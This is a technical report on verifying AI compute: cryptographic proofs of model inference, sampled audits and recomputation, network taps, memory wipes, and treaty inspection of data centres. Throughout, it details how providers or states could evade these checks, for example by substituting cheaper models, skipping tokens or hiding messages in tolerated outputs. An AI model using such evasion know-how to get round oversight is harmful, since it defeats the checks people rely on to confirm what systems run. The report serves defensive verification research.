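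Finite fields leave a loophole here too. If a cheating prover used the same false pair exactly p times, it would add p/(X + 9) to the left side, and because p counts as zero in the field, the term would vanish. This is possible in practice because running 16,384 tokens through the 32-billion-weight model that Solberg tested involves about 700 billion lookups, several hundred times p. Sable's prover splits the lookups into groups of at most about a billion, so no pair can occur p times in any group.

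### Opening the commitments and verifying

After the sumchecks and lookups, the verifier has claims about the value of committed data at random points. The prover proves these claims by opening the commitments. The verifier checks randomly chosen blocks of the expanded data against the Merkle roots, one of which is the published fingerprint of the weights, and confirms that the tokens in the statement match the question and answer.

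The verifier needs the fingerprint, the question, the answer and the proof, but not the weights or a GPU. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), checking a FlashProve proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one. A customer downloads 6.5 megabytes once, then about 19 megabytes for each request. These checking times and download sizes would suit an auditor better than someone chatting on a phone.

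The messages in these protocols can also leak secrets. In the sumcheck example, the verifier learned the coefficients 5, 7 and 2, which partly reveal the hidden row and column. A provider that wants to keep its weights secret has to mask such messages with random numbers, as FlashProve does. Sable leaves them unmasked, so its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable in its present form only for models whose weights are already public.

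### Why a proof costs more than the answer

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving takes so much computation, starting with the arithmetic. AI chips are very fast at multiplying 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Proof systems multiply field elements of 31 to 64 bits, or about 256 bits in older designs, and provers have hardly used the parts of the chip that make AI fast.

The prover also has to commit to the intermediate results, which the server would normally discard. For one 16,384-token text run through Qwen2.5-32B, a public model with 32 billion weights, Solberg counted about 600 billion committed numbers, almost twenty per weight. The prover has to encode and hash all of them. They do not fit in the GPU's memory or the host computer's, so Sable's prover works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values that it cannot store. FlashProve needs close to 300 gigabytes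 of ordinary memory in addition to the GPU's.

Long texts are even slower to prove because of attention. Each token is compared with every earlier token, so a text four times as long requires sixteen times as many comparisons, and each comparison needs its own lookup and committed value. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four separate texts of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384, though the total number of tokens was the same.

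### How the cost fell between 2024 and 2026

In 2024, zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens, which produces one new token. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) put ordinary inference with that model at under a tenth of a second per token. Proving each new token separately would therefore have taken roughly 9,000 times as long as generating it.

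DeepProve, a system from 2026, avoids much of this repetition by proving a whole generated answer at once. Xia and colleagues list its speed as 174 tokens a minute on ordinary server processors, but that is for a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with only 124 million weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) proposes using encryption-like privacy protections to check the computation. This made verifying one pass of a 7-billion-weight model about 15 times faster than with the best zero-knowledge method, but the paper acknowledges that its protocols do not offer the same guarantees as zero-knowledge proofs.

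On 11 August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced 20 million dollars in funding and claimed to have made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical. It reported 53 tokens a second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company labelled the results "alpha". By the time of Anthropic's release in November, Attestable had not published its code and no outside reviewer had confirmed the figures.

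FlashProve followed on 2 November. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and published the code. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that passes each token through only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights. One H100 processed about 110 tokens a second. Anthropic reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. That is more than 5,000 times as long per token, although part of the difference may come from the hardware.

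Solberg's Sable, also from November, proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents of rented computing. Solberg calculates that this is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and per token, though some of the improvement comes from a newer GPU.

| System | Date | Model | Reported proving speed | Hardware | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion weights | 2.6 tokens a second | One A100 GPU | Under 0.2 MB |
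| DeepProve | 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 2.9 tokens a second | Server processor, no GPU | Not listed |
| Attestable (vendor's claim) | August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU | 5 to 8 MB |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | 110 tokens a second | One H100 GPU | 19 MB |
| Sable (not zero-knowledge) | November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 44 tokens a second | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 141 MB |

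All of these figures come from the systems' developers. Xia and colleagues warn that such results are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in security level, number format and text length. Even so, proving an answer from a model that a company might sell was infeasible in 2024, and by the end of 2026 one rented GPU could do it slowly.

The overhead figures also depend on the baseline. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running the same model on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time across the test runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison covers only prompt processing, when the server takes in the customer's text. Writing a reply uses more GPU time per token because the server produces tokens one after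 another, so the multiple should be lower for a service that writes long answers. Sable's multiple of 41 to 50 would be higher if measured against an ordinary 8-bit server. Solberg compared the prover with Sable's own integer server, which took 2.7 times as long as the ordinary server to process a batch of 32 prompts.

### Proving only some of the answers

A provider could reduce the GPU time spent on proofs by proving only a random sample of its answers. If proving a request takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing it, then proving one request in 100 adds 70 to 95 per cent to the GPU time needed for processing, and one in 1,000 adds 7 to 9.5 per cent. The table below applies this to a service that handles a million requests a day, each with 1,024 tokens of text, with proofs generated at FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second.

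| Requests proved | Extra GPU time | H100s needed for proving |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 7,000 to 9,500 per cent | 108 |
| 1 in 100 | 70 to 95 per cent | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 to 9.5 per cent | 0.1 |

Even the smallest sample would probably catch a provider that cheated regularly. If the provider used a cheaper model for one request in every 100, the chance that 1,000 proofs a day would all miss the substituted answers would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. But someone who altered a single answer would escape detection 999 times out of 1,000. Someone other than the provider has to choose the sample, after the provider has fixed its answers, and any answer that the provider cannot prove has to count against it.

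Because of that last rule, a provider that does not know which answers it will have to prove must serve the integer model to everyone. Solberg's integer server produced text at 79 per cent of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit server when handling 32 requests at a time, so it used about 27 per cent more GPU time per token. For a service that proved one request in 1,000, that extra GPU time could easily cost more than the proofs.

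### The proved model and the served model

The difference between the integer model and the ordinary one causes problems even when cost is not a constraint. Anthropic's team took 192 stored replies from a conventional floating-point server and scored them against the integer version of the same model. According to Ticong, none of the replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position, so an honest provider would have failed a check that required such a match.

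The result is less surprising given how often the two models differ. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model prefers a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If differences occurred independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match in full only about once in 1,100 attempts.

Serving the integer model would remove the mismatch, but customers would get a slightly worse model. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 83.2 per cent for the 16-bit original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.0 per cent against 88.6. Ordinary 8-bit versions lost at most 0.4 points on either test. When the loss was measured by how well the model predicted ordinary text, Solberg traced about a third of it to the coarse rounding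 of the numbers that attention compares. Finer rounding would recover that part, but Solberg estimated that it would raise proving time by 30 per cent for texts of 4,096 tokens and by 68 per cent for texts of 16,384. FlashProve's developers did not run tests like MMLU or GSM8K on their integer model.

The choice also affects the safety test in the lab's case. The fingerprint M identifies the integer model, so the evaluator has to test that version. If she tests the floating-point original, the serving proof will refer to a model that nobody has examined.

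FlashProve also has a looser policy, which accepts some tokens that are not the integer model's first choice. This makes honest replies from a floating-point server more likely to pass. But a smaller version of the same model may also choose tokens that score well, so allowing more deviation could let more substitutes pass.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) takes a different approach. Song is an independent researcher with no part in Anthropic's project, despite the name. The provider keeps its normal floating-point server and records the inputs and outputs of each block of the computation. A prover then picks blocks at random and shows that each recorded output lies within the rounding error the hardware could have caused. Each check starts from the server's recorded inputs, so small errors do not build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, the method did not wrongly reject any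 of about 1.85 million honest matrix blocks.

In return, the scheme provides much weaker evidence. With the default settings, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer and still pass. If at least half is wrong, each sampled block has at least an even chance of exposing it, and the prover checks 105 blocks in each of three categories. The chance of missing the errors 105 times in a row is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that tries 2⁶⁴ times is very unlikely to pass. Song also offers a stricter setting that tolerates only a tenth of the computation being wrong, but it requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and 6.6 times as much proving work.

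Song argues that the default is strict enough for realistic cheating, because a provider that swaps in a cheaper model gets nearly every block wrong. A provider that mixed two models to stay under the limit would have to keep both loaded and would save less than half the cost of computing, though almost half is still a lot of money for a large provider. A provider could also skip earlier tokens that barely influence the answer, since the resulting errors would be small enough to pass as rounding. Song measured how much work this could save in texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and found a worst case of 34 to 55 per cent, or 19 to 37 per cent with an additional check.

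Song's evidence for the whole system is also weaker than Anthropic's. The main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds of GPU time. A test on a 30-billion-weight model did not hide the weights it used, and Song has not yet completed the argument that the faster version of the prover is zero-knowledge.

### What else a valid proof leaves open

FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models and handles at most 1,024 tokens, very roughly 750 English words, counting the question and answer together. The hidden instructions that many services place before a customer's question can exceed that limit on their own. Attestable and Sable handle about 16,000 tokens, which would cover most short conversations but not a long document or a day's work by an automated programmer.

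The proof also may not cover every token of the answer. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows the text in the window, so the speed of 110 tokens a second counts all the tokens the prover processes, most of which are context. Anthropic's researchers found no measurable difference in speed when they checked every token in the reply, but this check uses the looser rule for accepting tokens. FlashProve does not check random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers. A provider could also pass off a shortened answer as complete. Sable's proofs cover every generated token and the rule for stopping. When the server samples at random, they also show that the choices followed from a random seed that the provider could not pick.

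The customer also needs to get the fingerprint from a source she has reason to trust. If the provider sends it with the proof, the provider can commit to a cheap model, call it the premium one, and prove truthfully that the cheap model answered. With a public model, the customer can check Sable's fingerprint herself, because it is a plain Merkle root that anyone can recompute from the published weights. A company with secret weights has to rely on someone else to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the model, such as the evaluator who tested it or a public registry of audited models. FlashProve's fingerprint contains random numbers to keep the weights hidden, so even someone with the weights could not reproduce it without those numbers. The provider also has to repeat the preparation after about 16 million requests. If that produces a new fingerprint, someone has to confirm that it belongs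 to the same model.

FlashProve keeps the weights secret but not the model's design. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about the weights, and has left that problem for later. Proofs that sometimes fail can cause a similar leak. Song points out that when an honest provider cannot prove an answer, the customer learns something about the hidden computation.

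Finally, the mathematics has to match the software. Anthropic's team stated and proved FlashProve's security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They also wrote a verifier in Lean, which is slow but, by their proof, accepts only statements that the security theorem covers. Customers would normally use a faster C++ verifier that has no such guarantee, though the two agreed on every proof the team tested. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check that they match the paper. Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs. An error there could not make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could expose the weights, which stay secret only if the program masks its messages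 correctly.

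## Checking samples of logged work and finding work nobody logged

Proving only a random sample of a provider's answers can still expose regular cheating, and checking a sample takes much less computing if the jobs are rerun instead of proved. The operator of a data centre can log every job its machines run, with the input, the output, the model's fingerprint and the settings. It commits to the log with a Merkle tree and gives the verifier the root. The verifier picks entries at random, the operator opens them, and a computer that the verifier trusts runs those jobs again and compares the results. This method, recomputation, takes about as much computing as the original work if the hardware is similar, while FlashProve's proofs take 70 to 95 times as much GPU time.

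As with sampled proofs, the operator has to commit to its log before the verifier chooses which entries to check, and an entry that it cannot open counts as a failure. The main drawback is that the computer rerunning a job needs the weights and the customer's question in readable form, whereas a proof can hide the weights. The verifier must trust that computer to report accurate results, and the operator must trust it not to leak the data.

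### How many entries to check

Let f be the fraction of logged entries that break the rules. A randomly chosen entry is clean with probability 1 − f, so n random entries are all clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The verifier therefore catches at least one violation with probability

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If one entry in 1,000 breaks the rules and the verifier checks 5,000, the chance of missing every violation is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so P, the chance of catching at least one, is 99.3 per cent. For P to be 99 per cent, the verifier needs about 4.6/f checks, where f is the fraction of entries that break the rules. If one entry in a million breaks them, that is about 4.6 million checks. The last column of the table shows how long one H100 would take to prove the larger sample instead of rerunning it, if each entry had 1,024 tokens and the prover matched FlashProve's reported speed of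 110 tokens a second.

| Entries that break the rules | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of detection | Checks for a 99 per cent chance | GPU time to prove the 99 per cent sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 1.2 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 12 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 5 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 496 days |

The formula does not depend on the size of the log, so 5,000 checks work as well for a trillion entries as for a million. But one violation in 1,000 means a thousand violations in the smaller log and a billion in the larger. The verifier therefore has to decide how many violations would do real harm, then work out f from that number. Sampling is suited to detecting activities that take many jobs, such as training a model or running a large fraud. Like sampled proofs, it is nearly useless for catching a single harmful answer.

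The formula also assumes that the check detects every violation in the sample. If it detects only half of them, the verifier needs twice as many samples. Honest entries must also nearly always pass. If one honest entry in 1,000 failed by accident, 5,000 checks would produce about five false alarms, the same as the expected number of real violations if one entry in 1,000 were a violation.

### Cheats who cannot afford to be caught

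Sampling always leaves some chance of escape, so its value depends on what a cheat has to lose. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied the covert adversary, who cheats only when detection is unlikely enough. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states the condition for deterrence as

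p × C > G,

where p is the probability of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the expected gain. Suppose a company would save a million dollars by secretly serving a cheaper model and would lose a contract worth 100 million if a customer found out. Any chance of detection above 1 per cent makes the substitution a bad bet.

By the same condition, deterrence fails when G is larger than C, even if detection is certain. A state might value the decisive military advantage it expects from a secret AI programme above any penalty its rivals could impose. Detection would still warn those rivals.

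A defender has an advantage against a covert adversary because the adversary loses if it is caught once, whereas an open attacker can attack as often as it likes. *Fides*, an open-source testbed, includes a demonstration in which a simulated device hides one training step among periods of ordinary inference. In its model, each audit has about a 46 per cent chance of catching the device, so ten audits have a combined chance of more than 99.7 per cent. The third audit caught it in the demonstration run. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat has to anticipate inspection tools that do not exist yet. However, Cankaya points out that a cheat can build a private copy of the verification equipment and practise on it.

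### Recomputing work on GPUs

GPUs can round the same sum differently depending on the order in which they add its terms, so rerunning an honest operator's job may give a different result. A check that requires identical results would treat these differences as signs of cheating.

Cankaya proposes logging everything that determines the order of the calculations. The operator records the type of chip, the exact weights in the number format it served, how it divided the model among chips, and the software versions. During inference, the only relevant property that changes from moment to moment is the number of requests the GPU handles together, which the operator can record as a single whole number. The operator also has to avoid operations whose result depends on which of several parallel calculations finishes first. The verifier's computer can then imitate the original rounding in software,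 even on a different kind of processor. Cankaya demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a public model with 4 billion weights, using a proof-of-concept program that he did not optimise for speed. Slow recomputation matters less if the verifier reruns only a small sample, but both sides would need to test the imitation again whenever the operator changed its software.

A more tolerant verifier accepts small differences. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* compares the scores that models give to every possible next token and adds up the differences. Running the same model with different batch sizes changed the total by at most 10.9. After one more training step on a single example, the smallest difference was 471, and for a version rounded to 8 bits it was 3,499. The paper recommends accepting any total below a limit of 15 to 20. All the models tested had 8 billion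 weights or fewer, but the gap is wide enough that a tolerant check should still detect quite small changes to a model.

If the verifier accepts several outputs for one input instead of requiring an exact match, a dishonest operator can choose among them to send a hidden message. With two acceptable tokens at each of 1,000 positions, the operator could send 1,000 bits this way. Cankaya also expects disputes if different computers in the same audit get slightly different results.

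The verifier may also lack fast hardware that it trusts. Cankaya suggests giving a fast, untrusted machine only the input and keeping the operator's claimed output on a small, simple device that the verifier built. The fast machine cannot copy an output it never received, so it has to do the calculation to produce a match.

### Cheaper checks on a single answer

Sampling also works within one computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider use a Merkle tree to commit to the execution trace, the record of the intermediate values that a model computes on the way to an answer. The provider then opens a few entries along random paths from the output back to the input. Producing this evidence takes milliseconds, whereas full proofs for models with billions of weights took minutes in the systems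 they compared it with. The evidence is somewhat larger than those full proofs.

Checking only sampled paths saves time but weakens soundness, because a false step that affected one value among billions would probably lie off those paths. Anchuri and colleagues rely instead on the statistical property that models which behave differently also produce clearly different traces. They found this property in ResNet-18, an image classifier, and in Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. They also tried several ways of forging a trace, and all were detected, though a better forgery might not be. The method suits repeated audits of a provider that would face penalties if caught cheating, which is again a covert adversary.

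Another protocol is for customers who can hire two competing servers. If the servers disagree, a referee can identify the correct output in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the computation's length, so doubling the length adds only about one round. The method fails if both servers give the same wrong answer.

Multiparty computation lets two servers run a model on a user's question without either server being able to read it, and the user can hide a test of the model inside that question. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms* describes a scheme in which the user adds three extra tokens at random positions and prevents them from influencing the real text. She knows in advance which scores the advertised model gives them. The servers cannot tell which tokens are the test, so if they ran a cheaper model, its scores on those tokens would reveal the switch. On Llama-2-7B with a 128-token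 prompt, the scheme took 22 seconds to produce one token, while the proof system zkLLM took 370 seconds. A hundred tokens took 38 minutes with the scheme and almost ten hours with zkLLM.

In this version, a server could skip one real token and still pass whenever the test did not include that token, which would happen 98 per cent of the time with 128 real tokens and three extra ones. The researchers therefore also add one of 100 secret noise patterns to the text. A small program then guesses from the model's output which pattern the user chose. If the server skipped a token, the guess would be right at most 1 per cent of the time. When the server does the work honestly, the guess is right about 99 per cent of the time. If the program's errors at different positions were independent, an honest server would fail at least once in a 128-token prompt about 72 per cent of the time. The verifier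 would have to allow some errors, which would make cheating easier.

The scheme also assumes that the weights are public and that the servers do not all collude. A lab with a secret model could not use it, because the user, or someone she trusts, has to run the model beforehand to learn the correct scores.

### Work outside the log

Even a perfect audit of a log cannot reveal jobs that the operator left out. An accountant can check every receipt in a shop and still miss a sale that nobody recorded. Better cryptography does not solve this, because a proof covers only the data the operator committed to, and that data does not include undeclared computation.

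*Fides* offers both random sampling and a cryptographic method for proving that a forbidden operation does not appear in a recorded set. The cryptographic method caught a hidden training step in all 20 trials, while sampling caught it in about 40 to 50 per cent of audits. But the proof covers only the recorded set, so a device that ran the training step without recording it could still produce a valid proof. The testbed uses simulated records rather than real GPUs.

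*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), from a RAND-led team, gives inspectors two tasks. They must confirm that declared work follows the rules and that no large undeclared work exists, either on spare capacity in known data centres or in data centres that nobody has reported. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, because watching smaller ones would intrude on many harmless activities.

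### Recording the traffic

In a known data centre, an independent record of everything that enters and leaves can expose missing log entries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing network taps, which copy passing data, on every wire that carries information between the data centre and the outside world. The taps would publish only hashes of the data, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash.

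Cankaya's MIRI design builds a full inspection system around such taps. He intends it for two rival states and for AI chips that operators have already installed. It works as follows:

1. A splitter copies the light in each optical fibre that leads into or out of a group of servers. The tap hashes the copied traffic and sends the hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy, which confirms that the tap has sent out nothing else. It keeps the traffic.
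3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator brings the traffic behind them into a sealed room in the data centre, along with the settings needed to rerun the jobs.
4. At least three computers in the room rebuild and rerun the jobs, then check them against the agreed rules. The operator trusts one computer, the verifier another and a third party the third, and each comes from a different supply chain.
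5. A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree. If they find no problem, it can consist of just the hashes they checked.

An operator in this system cannot simply omit a job from its log, because the job's traffic would be unexplained. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to recompute nearly all outgoing traffic from the incoming traffic. He leaves open how practical this is, since data centres also carry file transfers, remote logins and other traffic that no model produced.

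The design does not need a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic devices that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In his system, each side trusts its own computers and checks the other's output. Both sides need to inspect only simple physical parts, such as splitters made of two glass fibres fused together, one-way links and enclosures.

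Inference is the easier case because a few hundred chips can serve a model as one closed group, with only questions, answers and routine files crossing its boundary. In training, much larger groups exchange enormous amounts of data, and tapping those links would cost far more. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to add less than 10 per cent to the cost of the hardware, and ideally under 1 per cent, but nobody has built the full system to measure its cost.

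Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback in this plan. They would remove the need for the sealed room, because no machine that the verifier controls would have to read the operator's secrets. Cankaya used zkLLM as his benchmark, but FlashProve is much faster, so speed may no longer be the main obstacle for inference. The proofs still need whole numbers, while ordinary servers use floating-point numbers and round the results. Cankaya considers reproducing that rounding inside a proof an open problem.

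### Memory wipes, power meters and people

Traffic records are less useful for detecting work that stays inside the machines for a long time. A covert training run has to store its changing weights somewhere between steps, and a memory wipe can check for them. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it from random locations. If the machine returns them all, it had no room for anything else, such as hidden weights. The operator can then reload an approved model.

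The machine could cheat by storing the random data elsewhere and fetching it on request, so the verifier times each reply. According to Cankaya, reading a server's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, and fetching from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. He knows of no experiment showing that this difference can be measured over a data centre's network. He estimates that wiping the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes and wiping its disks would take hours.

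A data centre's metered power use gives an estimate of its total computation. If that estimate is much higher than the log accounts for, some work was not logged. Even small errors in the estimate matter, because with an error of 2 per cent, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 2,000. The RAND-led team lists converting sensor readings into a reliable estimate of computation as an unsolved problem.

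Physical inspection supports these checks. Someone has to watch who enters the building and confirm that no cable bypasses a tap. Cankaya also proposes that inspectors send randomly chosen components to a laboratory, and that guards come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

The RAND-led team combines technical and human methods in six approaches and judges that each approach could verify compliance alone if states implemented it fully.

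| Approach | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of their own work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and operators may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
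| Analogue sensors | Power readings give the total computation, and trusted chips rerun samples of declared work | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie without being detected |
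| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence from human, cyber and signals sources | Outsiders find the evidence hard to confirm |

The team drew on 18 expert interviews and concluded that cheaters could probably get around the technical approaches until research makes substantial progress. The approaches that rely on people need less preparation. Combining approaches should help. If three of them each had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only one time in eight. The team calls the six approaches "largely independent", but a state that controlled both the guards and the chip supply could still weaken several at once.

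### False alarms and faulty equipment

A failed check does not by itself show what went wrong, and Cankaya separates three cases. If the operator cannot produce the data behind a hash, or the data does not match it, the operator has failed the check. If the data matches but recomputation gives a different result, the operator may have lied, or the settings or equipment may have been wrong. If the computers in the sealed room disagree with one another, no verdict leaves the room and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

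When a check finds an anomaly, investigators have to tell cheating from accident. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, and inspection software can misclassify an unusual case. The risk of detection won't deter a state that can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if its rival treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. He wants both sides to test the system beforehand to learn its usual errors, and to agree on a procedure that reveals more information step by step until the cause is clear, though he leaves the details of that procedure open.

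The computers can automatically compare a model's fingerprint with a list of approved models. Checking whether someone used an approved model for fraud is harder because it requires judging what the text means. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for this, but they would miss some fraud and flag some legitimate use, and a cheat might write text to mislead them.

Either side might tamper with a device before installation, and Cankaya considers it close to impossible to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden alterations, so his design has each side's computers check the other's. Even a blocked verdict can leak information, because a computer that has been tampered with could be set to fail as a signal. The parties therefore need to agree on how many faults they will tolerate. Leaks matter far more in the sealed room than among the servers, because the room's computers handle model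 weights and customers' data, and some belong to the verifier. But the room might hold only three racks of equipment, so it is easier to guard closely than a whole data centre.

### Hidden data centres and AI 2040

Taps and meters work only where somebody has installed them, so inspectors have to search for the chips in data centres that nobody has reported. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) builds an international agreement around this search. In its scenario, published as a recommendation and not a forecast, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

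Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* summarises how the two countries would prevent hidden computing. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, establish where all existing chips are, and move old and new chips into secure data centres that both sides can audit. New chips are easier to control because only a few companies, such as NVIDIA and Huawei, can design them. Chips already sold are harder to find, since their owners may have moved or resold them. To find them, the agreement would depend more on sales records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers than on cryptography.

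Inside the audited data centres, the plan relies on network taps and recomputation. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm building prototypes for this approach, published a status report on the 17 engineering workstreams it needs. According to *Fides*, which repeats the grades, Amodo rated four workstreams as active, six as not started, seven as not on track, and memory wipes as uncertain. These numbers add up to 18, so either one is wrong or a workstream was counted twice. Even so, well over half of the workstreams were behind or had not started. The software needed to make inference reproducible had not been started, and security for the recomputation servers was not on track.

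Amodo Design says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) that it is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on one rack of NVIDIA H200 processors. It is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes. The pilot uses DiFR, a statistical method that tolerates the small differences between GPU runs. One rack is much smaller than a site with tens of thousands of chips, where the taps would have to handle all the other traffic that Cankaya worries about.

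The start-up Lucid Computing is testing how well such equipment withstands attack. It has instrumented racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes comparing combinations of evidence, including power readings, network data and recomputation, to find which survive attack and at what cost. A government-funded team of attackers has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

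## Verifying claims about how a model was trained

An inspector who samples a data centre's log can check that individual jobs ran as declared. A claim about training has to connect thousands or millions of such jobs to one finished set of weights. If the lab wants to show where the model with fingerprint M came from, it can make three kinds of claim:

- A process claim is that particular steps, run on particular data from a particular starting point, produced the weights.
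- An outcome claim is that the weights achieve a stated result, such as an error below some limit, however the lab obtained them.
- A property claim is that one fact holds about the training. The run might have used less than a certain amount of computing, left out certain data, or added noise to protect the people in the data.

An outcome proof doesn't help a novelist who suspects that a lab trained on her books, because a model trained on stolen novels may score as well as any other. It might satisfy a school that paid a company to adapt a model to its syllabus, since the school mainly cares whether the adapted model works.

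Governments already rely on property claims. The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training used more than about 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). A US executive order of 2023 had a similar threshold of 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) points out that both rules depend on developers' own reports, and argues that a treaty on AI would have the same weakness. Inspectors check compliance with the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification system.

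A developer can estimate the total computation used to train a model with a common rule of thumb, which is six operations per weight for every token of training text. By that rule, a model with 405 billion weights passes the EU's threshold after about 4 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, which is that size, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. A lab that wanted to appear to be under the threshold could understate either the number of weights or the number of tokens.

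Other disputes concern training data. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) cites Italy's March 2023 ban on ChatGPT during a privacy investigation, and artists' complaints that the image generator Stable Diffusion had been trained on millions of copyrighted pictures. In both cases, the developer would have had to open that data to settle the question.

### What a training step adds to the proof

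Like a proof of an answer, a proof of a training step has to cover a forward pass through the model. It also has to cover the backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the error, and the update, which changes the weights.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. If w is 2, the input is 3 and the right answer is 12, the model outputs 6 and its squared error is 36. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as w changes. Here it is 2 × (6 − 12) × 3 = −36. The update subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, say a hundredth, so the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (−36) = 2.36. The model would now output 7.08, which is closer to 12. To prove this training step, the developer commits to the old weight, the example and the new weight, then proves that this arithmetic produces the new weight from the other two.

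A language model has billions of weights, and the gradient of each one depends on the computation in every later layer. The prover must account for all the gradients and all the intermediate values of the forward pass. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. The usual update rule, Adam, also requires square roots and divisions, which are harder to prove than sums and products.

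Functions that are not sums of products need separate treatment in both directions. ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, passes a gradient back unchanged if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise. Sun and colleagues handle this by having the prover commit to two numbers for each input, its size and a marker that is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. For an input of −4, the size is 4 and the marker is 0. Three equations then have to hold:

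- input = size × (2 × marker − 1), which gives 4 × (−1) = −4
- output = size × marker, which gives 0
- gradient passed back = gradient received × marker, which gives 0 whatever arrives.

The verifier combines the three equations using a random number and checks them all at once.

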